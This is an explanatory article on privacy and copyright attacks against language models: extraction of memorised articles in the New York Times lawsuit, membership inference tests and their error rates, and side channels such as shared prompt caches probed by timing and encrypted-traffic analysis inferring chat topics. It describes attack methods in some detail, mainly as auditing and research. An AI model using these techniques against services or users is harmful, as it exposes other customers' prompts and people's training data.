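In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit and accused the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to TorrentFreak's *OpenAI* (2024), the company argued that the newspaper's examples took tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times replied in March that the charge was "as irrelevant as it is false". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI’s motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024) quotes the newspaper as explaining that it gave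 GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its own articles, and needed to do so only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

The word "hack" overstates what the Times did, which was to question a chatbot through an ordinary account in search of its own articles. OpenAI had a better argument about the number of attempts. Successful examples show that a model can reproduce an article, but they don't show how often it does unless the failures are counted too. OpenAI was still pursuing this argument in March 2026, when it asked for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

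The lawsuit has since produced measurements on a much larger scale. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the case in its favour without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles from the Times and the other news companies suing it. He found 24 cases of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The news companies' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

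These rates describe ordinary use, in which people seldom ask for old newspaper articles. They are also low partly because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* reports over a billion users a week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 weekly conversations with copied text.

Both sides also ran experiments to measure how much memorised text they could extract from the models. OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts, much as the company had accused the Times of doing, on one article from each of 19 news outlets. After more than 9,400 prompts, he had recovered an average of 2.3% of each article. Experts for the Times and two other groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts and had access to unreleased models. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients'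 articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each.

OpenAI presents these figures as proof that copying is negligible even under extreme conditions. The figures are far below the results for famous novels, probably because most news articles have fewer copies online. But the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the share were close to 2.6% for those articles, the models could reproduce parts of more than 150,000 of them.

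In a July 2026 motion, the Times and its allies, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of those they had requested for the sample. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. If their allegations are true, the rate of 0.00012% could be too low, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI's filter may also have removed copying from later conversations. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million records from before it introduced the filter.

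On November 2, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for Judge Stein's decision. The central question is whether training on the articles was fair use, a defence in US law that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

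Two US judges found in 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, in cases that book authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. Ahmed and colleagues point out that, according to both judgments, the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. An experiment like the one Ahmed and colleagues ran would have addressed that gap, but we can't know whether it would have changed either result.

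### The Munich rulings

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the text a model outputs and the memorised version inside it can be infringing copies. They cite the case as an example of simple prompts being enough to extract the material. The ruling was under appeal when they published in January 2026.

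The Munich regional court took the same view in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, an American AI music company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which stores an imperfect but recognisable version of the original. They had heard about academic research on recovering training data and concluded that a model from which people can extract a song contains a copy of it. A British court had decided the opposite when the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI.

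The comparison with an MP3 suits a heavily memorised song or novel but is much weaker for the rest of the training data. Anyone can play an MP3 from start to finish, whereas most of the attempts by Ahmed's team recovered a tenth of a book or less. Under the Munich court's reasoning, extraction is therefore central to a copyright claim, since it may be the only way to show which works a model contains.

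### Whether a ban on extraction could hide the evidence

A provider can forbid extraction in its terms of service, as OpenAI says it did, but such a ban seems to have little effect once a lawsuit is under way. OpenAI's accusation of hacking did not end the Times's case, and experts on both sides later tried to extract articles on a much larger scale. OpenAI's web page about the lawsuit lists the rulings in its favour, and none of them excludes Exhibit J. The page does mention a study that the plaintiffs withdrew, but they withdrew it because their lawyers had not disclosed that they had funded it.

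The ban matters more before anyone sues, because someone who suspects a company copied their work needs examples to make the accusation credible and usually has to get them from the company's own service. The Times could afford a consultant and a long argument over whether his prompts were allowed. A novelist working alone may give up if the provider closes her account, and a university may decide the legal risk of a study is too high.

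Court-ordered evidence is a poor substitute for extraction experiments. The Times sued in December 2023, but Judge Wang did not order OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations until November 2025. By July 2026, the plaintiffs counted at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their efforts to get evidence from the company. OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy. It removed identifying details, but those users had no part in the dispute. An extraction experiment on the Times's own articles exposes nobody's conversations. Much of the evidence is also redacted in the public filings, so it is of little use to other authors or researchers.

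Technical safeguards may hide more than a contract can. They reduce copying in ordinary use, which is good in itself, but in the United States they could also help a company dismiss any text that is still extracted as contrived, because extracting it must have taken unusual effort. OpenAI's brief makes this argument about the experts' 250 million prompts. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which supports OpenAI on fair use, argues in one heading that courts should judge a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". On that view, 24 copies in 20 million conversations would matter more than a novel that researchers extracted by defeating the safeguards. Under the Munich reasoning, the extracted novel would be strong evidence however hard it was to get, because it would show that the model contained a copy.

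Once people have downloaded a model, its provider can't stop tests on it by closing accounts. The earlier study of Llama 3.1 70B needed no access to a commercial service, and Ahmed's team used its results to choose which books to try on Claude and GPT-4.1.

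## Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a document was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. Extraction identifies only the documents a model can reproduce, which are a very small part of what it was trained on. An author or regulator can use membership inference to check a provider's claims about its training data, but an attacker can use it to learn that a patient's record was included. On large language models, it often does little better than guessing.

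### Two kinds of error

A membership test is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the document was not in the training data. The tester computes a score for the document, such as the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the document's tokens. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and flags the document as a member of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

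Suppose someone tests 1,000 documents, and the developer trained on 100 of them. If the test detects 10% of the training documents and has a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so nearly half of the flagged documents were not used in training. The table shows what can happen at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
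|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |

Reaching 92% requires a better test, because making the same test's threshold stricter also reduces the number of members it catches. If it catches a tenth as many, its flags are no more reliable than before. Reliability also depends on the share of documents that are members. If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000 documents, the original test would flag one member and about ten non-members.

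Average accuracy, the share of all documents that the test classifies correctly, doesn't show these differences. The original test correctly classifies 901 of the 1,000 documents, or 90.1%, but a test that never flagged anything would score 90.0%. Using equal numbers of members and non-members doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 of each, a test that flags 100 members and no non-members has an accuracy of 55%. A test that flags 550 members and 450 non-members has the same accuracy, but its flags are too unreliable to support an accusation against a company.

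*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing tests by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. Many papers still report the AUC, the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all false positive rates, it doesn't show how well a test does at low ones. In an image-recognition experiment in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), a simple loss test had an AUC of 0.61 but was close to chance at low false positive rates.

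### The first tests, on shopping and hospital records

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for testing whether a record was in a model's training data. The team used Google's and Amazon's services to train models that sorted shoppers by their purchases, each on 10,000 records. Such models often behave differently on records from their training data, for instance by giving more confident answers. To learn this difference, the team built "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training records it knew. It then trained another program to tell from a shadow model's answers whether a record had been in that model's training data, and applied the program to the target.

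The median accuracy was 94% for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's. For Google's models, it was still 90% when the team made up all the data for the shadow models. On a model trained on Texas hospital records, accuracy was over 70%. These results established that a model's answers can reveal whose records its owner used to train it, which in medicine can reveal a diagnosis. Because the figures are averages, they don't show how many patients an attacker could have identified with confidence.

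An attacker needs less certainty than an auditor. In the example with 1,000 documents, if the test flags a record, the chance that it was in the training data rises from 10% to 53%. That might be enough for an unscrupulous insurer but probably not for a court, so a mediocre test may do more to harm patients than to help authors.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes outsiders' claims that a record was in the training data from privacy audits that a model's owner carries out before release. The owner has a large advantage because it knows which records it trained on and can count the test's mistakes.

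Carlini and colleagues also introduced a stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, which they found ten times more powerful at low false positive rates. A low loss proves little by itself, because any competent model will predict a standard legal notice well. With LiRA, the tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and compares two likelihoods:

likelihood ratio = likelihood of the observed loss if the document was in the training data / likelihood if it was not

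Suppose the reference models' losses average 2.8 with the document and 3.0 without it, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.8 from the target model is then *e*², or about seven, times as likely if the developer used the document as if it didn't. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box test at extremely low false positive rates. But training even one large language model is too expensive for most testers, and LiRA needs dozens.

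### Near-chance results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests that need less computation on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. One test used the model's loss on the passage. Three others compared that loss with another model's loss, the passage's compressed size, or the loss on slightly altered copies. The fifth used only the passage's least predictable tokens. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate portion held back for testing, so Duan's team knew which passages were in the training data.

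No test reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. Across the whole Pile, the best AUC for the largest model was 0.558. One likely reason is that developers usually train a language model on each document only about once, so each document has little effect on the model. The tests worked better on other models whose developers had repeated the training data.

Members and non-members are also hard to separate because their text overlaps. In biomedical papers held back from training, 41% of seven-word sequences on average also appeared somewhere in the training data. For GitHub code the figure was 77%. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still lists such repetition among the main obstacles. The tests can also miss training text that has been reworded, which is worse for privacy because a confidential launch date is just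 as exposed if the tester has it in slightly different words. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in passages from the training data, the tests often classified them as non-members more firmly than text the model had never seen.

Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7. They typically used documents written after the model's training as non-members, since the developer could not have trained on them. When Duan's team did the same with Wikipedia articles, comparing members from before March 2020 with articles from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. But newer articles mention newer events, so the test could have been detecting the articles' age rather than membership.

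Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, confirmed this suspicion by replacing the older members with Wikipedia articles from the portion of the Pile held back from training. Neither group was then in the training data, so a sound test should have found no difference between them (an AUC of about 0.5), but the AUC was still 0.7. An auditor who relied on that comparison would have wrongly accused Pythia's developers of training on the held-out articles.

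### Stronger tests and a fairer benchmark

These tests might have failed because they used too little compute. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of a large web collection. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. Repeating text raised the AUC. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes over half the text gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

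In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members and found that 713 were. Half of the texts available for that experiment were members, which makes the result look better than it would in many audits. If only one text in ten had been a member, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

None of the 713 training-set members could be extracted with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor therefore can't use membership testing and extraction interchangeably.

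In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters from OLMo 2, a family whose developers published the training data for every stage. They matched documents from the training data with documents outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and discarded outside documents that overlapped heavily with the training data. They also trained a classifier on the documents' words alone, without access to the model. It did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, so differences in wording could not explain a successful test.

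Of 18 membership tests, the best two had an average AUC of only 0.68. One needed labelled examples of members and non-members. The other, the simple comparison with compressed size, dates from 2021 and beat every newer method that didn't need labelled examples. The tests performed better as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but hardly improved after that.

Results varied widely between kinds of text. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, but 0.62 on general web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the AUCs for GSM8K were 0.95 to 1.00. An auditor may therefore have a good chance of detecting that a model was trained on a maths benchmark, but a journal publisher has almost no chance of detecting that one was trained on its papers.

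Shi and colleagues then repeated the tests without matching members to non-members. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss test and fell by 0.31 for the compression test. An auditor with a poor comparison set therefore can't assume the result is too high and adjust it downward.

Fine-tuned models, which developers adapt by training them further on a smaller collection, are easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that caught 14.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. The test focuses on tokens that the model predicted wrongly, where memorised text still received an unusually high probability. With 100 members among 1,000 documents,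 it would flag 14 members and about one non-member. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters may therefore put those patients at much greater risk than the general results suggest.

### Why a flag does not prove that a company used a document

A better score would not necessarily satisfy a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that no membership test on ordinary documents can prove that a commercial model's developer used them, because nobody can establish the false positive rate. For a document *x*, that rate is

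false positive rate = Pr(the test flags *x* | the developer trained the model without *x*)

To estimate the test's false positive rate for a document *x*, an investigator would have to train the model many times without *x* but otherwise unchanged, and count how often the test still flagged *x*. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the money to do this. They can test other documents that the developer didn't use, but the model may behave differently on those than on *x*.

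Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. An investigator replaces "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne" throughout the first book and finds that a model predicts the published version better. This doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the book, because a model trained only on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites would also predict the published name better. Authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence, which is open to the same objection.

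Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how a company could defend itself if an auditor accused it in court of unlawfully using certain sensitive records. The company could run the auditor's test on very similar records it had never used. The test would often flag those too, which would discredit the auditor.

These arguments show that a membership score can't settle a case alone, but it might still help persuade a court to order the company to disclose its training data. Zhang and colleagues also describe three kinds of evidence that they consider sound. One is verbatim recovery of a long passage, as in the book experiments. Another is a canary, a meaningless random code that a publisher hides in a web page before AI companies collect it. If the publisher picks the code from *N* equally likely possibilities, and the model ranks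 it among its *k* most probable, then

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

If a model wasn't trained on the real code, or canary, it would rank that code in the top ten of 1,000 possible codes at most 1% of the time. Nobody has to retrain the model to establish this, because a model that never saw the code is no more likely to favour it than any other. The remaining option is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which owners can detect in a model even when only 5% of the training text carries it. Neither canaries nor watermarks help a novelist whose unmarked book is already online.

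### Testing many documents together

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as all the chapters of an author's books, by combining weak signals from many documents. Suppose members score higher than non-members by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. For a single document, this gives an AUC of about 0.53, which is nearly useless. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/1000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The gap is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the gap.

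In the version by Maini and colleagues, an author supplies published texts and comparable unpublished ones, such as rejected drafts. The investigator uses part of each set to learn which of 52 membership scores work for that kind of writing, then applies the best combination to the rest. On Pythia, the method correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile using at most 1,000 texts from each, and about 100 were enough for more than half of them. When neither set had been in the training data, it produced no false positives. The team required a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference between the two sets less than 10% of the time. That is a lenient standard for an accusation, but many of the p-values were far lower.

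*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that membership tests work on language models only when the tester combines several documents. An author's main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs in quality and structure from its drafts, and that other websites may quote it. A model could favour the published version for either reason. The experiments on the Pile don't resolve this objection, because both sets of documents were the same kind of finished text.

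Dataset inference also needs the model's loss, which customers can't calculate on services that have withdrawn log-probabilities. Maini and colleagues suggest giving access to a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that needs only the model's answers, but it may fail if the developer used less than half of the disputed texts. The original form of dataset inference, from 2021, had the related purpose of showing that someone had derived a model from an owner's private training data.

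### When a model counts as anonymous in European law

Under European data protection law, the burden is on the company to show that membership tests fail on its model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so companies have an interest in arguing that a trained model contains only anonymous numbers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, addressed that argument in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

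Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. In slides from April 2025, the EDPB (2025) paraphrased the standard as "very unlikely". National authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

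The opinion lists membership inference, a way to obtain information from a model, among the attacks a company might test, along with recitation of training data. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. Passing the tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the company tried. If an authority can't confirm from the company's documents that the protections work, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

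The opinion cites the paper by Zhang and colleagues, but their main objection is weaker here because a company knows its own training data and can set up a fair comparison and count the test's mistakes. The greater danger is that the company will choose a weak test. An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the model reveals little, or only that the test is poor. Even a strong test with a low average score could identify a few patients with unusual records, and the legal standard protects each of them. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is therefore a better measure than the AUC, though the opinion requires neither and gives no number for "insignificant".

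A provider can't meet the standard just by restricting its API. According to the opinion, controls on a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but authorities should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract.

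## Timing and traffic leaks in chatbot services

Extraction and membership inference both work from a model's output. A side channel can leak information even to someone who never sees that output, because reply times and message sizes depend on what the service is processing. This usually puts the service's customers at risk, rather than the people in its training data. Reply times have shown whether another customer recently sent a certain prompt, and the sizes of encrypted messages can hint at what a user is discussing.

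### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

Before a model writes a reply, it processes the whole prompt, and for each token it calculates numbers that it uses to process later tokens. Many prompts begin with the same text. For instance, a shop's customer-service bot may put the same ten pages of instructions before every question. With prompt caching, the provider stores the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. The model then processes only the new part, so the reply starts sooner. Caching also saves money. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input on its GPT-5 models.

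The danger arises when all customers share one cache, because a customer can then infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A company could use this to check whether anyone was using a template stolen from it, and a snoop could use it to check whether anyone was working on a particular confidential document. Either would already need to have the exact text, and a fast reply would not identify the other customer.

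Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether providers share caches in this way. They sent random prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginnings from another and timed the replies. For comparison, they also timed replies to new random prompts. If the accounts share a cache, the prompts with repeated beginnings should get faster replies. Otherwise, both kinds of prompt are new to the second account's cache, and their reply times should follow the same distribution.

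A single fast reply proves little, because times also depend on the network and on how busy the servers are. The team therefore compared whole sets of times with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time *t*, the test compares the share of replies in each set that had arrived by then. The test statistic, *D*, is the largest gap:

*D* = max over *t* of [share of familiar prompts answered by *t* − share of new prompts answered by *t*]

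Suppose the replies arrived as follows:

| Time since sending | Familiar beginnings answered | New prompts answered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| 0.3 seconds | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 0.4 seconds | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Here *D* is 0.6. With *n* times in one set and *m* in the other, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large is approximately

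*p* ≈ exp(−2*D*² × *nm* / (*n* + *m*))

The team collected 250 timings for each set, which would make *p* about 10⁻³⁹ in this example. It reported caching only if *p* was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a gap of at least 27 percentage points, or slightly more after correcting for repeated tests.

Unlike outsiders who run membership tests, the auditors could control the false positive rate, because anyone can generate prompts that nobody has sent before. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the test did not detect caching on DeepSeek's chat model even though DeepSeek had announced a caching feature by the time of the audit.

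### Seven providers with one cache for everyone

The team tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers on at least one model. The table gives the average precision, which measures how well a single reply time separated cached prompts from new ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

| Provider | Model with a shared cache | Average precision |
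|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 0.80 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 0.79 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 |

The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared its cache only among users in the same organisation. OpenAI did the same for its chat model GPT-4o mini, but all customers shared the cache for its embedding model. Each test on a chat model cost at most $8.44, so almost any customer could have afforded to check.

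The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only, which was not public knowledge. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with others. In a decoder-only model, the calculation for each token uses only the tokens before it. In other embedding models, it uses the entire text, so changing the last sentence changes the calculations for the first. Only a decoder-only model can therefore reuse stored calculations when two prompts begin alike but end differently, and text-embedding-3-small did reuse them.

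This detail is probably of little use to a competitor, since virtually all chat models are decoder-only and developers of embedding models already choose between two well-known designs. But the team learned it from the same comparison that checked customers' privacy, without needing to attack the model, so a provider could not have allowed one use of the results while forbidding the other. An earlier version of the paper, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, presents the same study as an attack. The team later changed "timing attacks" in the title to "auditing".

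In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified every provider where they had detected caching, then waited 60 days before publishing. They report that at least five providers made changes, and that some stopped sharing caches between organisations. Ending this sharing was a more complete fix than OpenAI and Google could make when Carlini's team recovered a model's last layer. Separate caches remove the leak between customers, and honest users lose only some of the savings from sharing.

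### How a gateway undid the separation

The providers' fix depended on telling customers apart. Many customers now reach models through a gateway, a company that offers models from many providers through one interface. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports 10 million users. It normally forwards users' requests with its own credentials, so a provider may treat all those users as one customer with one cache.

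Fahey, at Northeastern University, tested three providers through OpenRouter between November 12 and December 8, 2025. When he used the providers directly, he found no sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter, he found it at all three:

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | 100% of requests | No sharing found |
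| Fireworks | No sharing found | Found by timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

The percentages come from usage figures that Groq and OpenAI include with each reply, which show how much of the prompt came from the cache. The timing test did not detect the cache sharing at either company. In one direct test on Groq, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones. An auditor who measured only response times would have cleared two of the three providers, so the usage figures are important for outside testing.

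Fahey contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of his paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code. He invited OpenRouter to view it but heard nothing more. In *Is implicit caching prompt retention*, OpenRouter argues that short-lived caching is not data retention and notes that it documents which services cache prompts so that customers can avoid them. That may settle how long a provider keeps a prompt, but it leaves open whether another customer can detect the prompt while it is cached.

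Fahey tried only one model per provider. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 28 closed chat models in OpenRouter's rankings of its most-used models in one week of summer 2026. It found sharing between accounts on 12 models and no sharing on one. Tests on another 11 were inconclusive, and the other four were not tested. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the text that the 28 processed, though the share of traffic exposed may have been different because OpenRouter may send requests for the same model along different routes. The results show that sharing was still common on popular models months after Fahey's report.

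Other gateways share OpenRouter's problem. Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways, and none assigned customers separate provider credentials by default. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's prompts through all five gateways, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as the provider. Giving every customer a separate cache is difficult for operators. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates extra organisations only on request. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with thousands of customers on one Anthropic account must therefore put some of them in the same workspace, unless they bring their own credentials.

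In most cases, a malicious customer could learn only whether a guess was right. Sun's team recovered unknown text in one controlled experiment. It hid eight words, each chosen from the same four possibilities, in a prompt from one of its own accounts and identified all eight from another account. Random guessing would get all eight right once in 65,536 attempts. The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls, but the team estimated that it would take 98,370 requests if each word were chosen from 2,048 possibilities. The team found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a live service, so the more realistic threat is an attacker confirming that a known document is in use.

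### Separate caches or disguised ones

A provider that wants to keep the savings from a shared cache might instead try to hide the timing difference, most simply by delaying each reply by a random amount. Suppose caching saves 10 milliseconds and the random delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. One reply then reveals very little, but averaging 100 replies reduces the standard error to 2 milliseconds, which is small enough to reveal the difference. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows mathematically that independent random delays must be many times larger than the difference they hide. Delays that long would cancel much of the benefit of caching.

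*Mirage* (2026) proposes a more selective defence, which slows replies only when a series of requests looks like probing, so ordinary customers would keep their fast replies. But an auditor sends the same kind of requests as an attacker and would get slowed replies too. The auditor could confirm that this attack fails, but couldn't tell whether the service used separate caches or a well-disguised shared one. If the disguise later failed, customers would face a risk that the auditor had been unable to detect.

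Withholding the usage figures would have a similar drawback. Customers need them to check their bills, and OpenAI now also offers diagnostics that show why a customer's prompt missed the cache. These details are harmless if they concern only the customer's own prompts. Sun and colleagues therefore favour sharing only the public part of a prompt, such as the standard instructions of a widely used coding assistant, and keeping the rest separate for each customer. In their simulation, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%, whereas complete separation raised them to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original. Partial sharing requires providers to let gateways label each customer's requests and to enforce the labels. None of the providers they measured offered this.

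### How encrypted messages hint at a chat's topic

The cache audits involved only a provider and its customers. An eavesdropper, such as a café Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government agency, can watch encrypted messages pass between a user and a chatbot without having an account or sending the chatbot anything.

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. In the usual form of web encryption,

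size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chatbots make message sizes more revealing because they stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Suppose a chatbot replies "Please see a doctor", one token at a time, and each message has 100 bytes of overhead. An eavesdropper sees messages of 106, 104, 102 and 107 bytes and can subtract the overhead to get token lengths of 6, 4, 2 and 7, counting the spaces. Many other phrases fit those lengths, but far fewer sensible answers fit a sequence of several hundred lengths.

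In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024) trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into plausible sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The internet company Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each message. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that such padding, together with sending tokens in groups, has since made the original attack ineffective.

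In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found that this did not end the problem. They tried to recognise only a topic, rather than reconstruct the words, from the overall pattern of message sizes and the pauses between them. This pattern can survive even when a provider groups tokens, which hides their individual lengths. An answer about law may differ from one about cookery in its length, its wording and the rhythm at which the model produces it.

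The researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

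The reported score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite was the least exposed, at 71.2%.

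### What 100% precision at 10,000 to 1 means

About half of the conversations in the experiment concerned money laundering, but a real eavesdropper would find very few. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% even when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations. For eight, it was still 100% when the classifier caught half. These are some of the results:

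| Model and provider | Precision when catching 5% | When catching 20% | When catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft Azure | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

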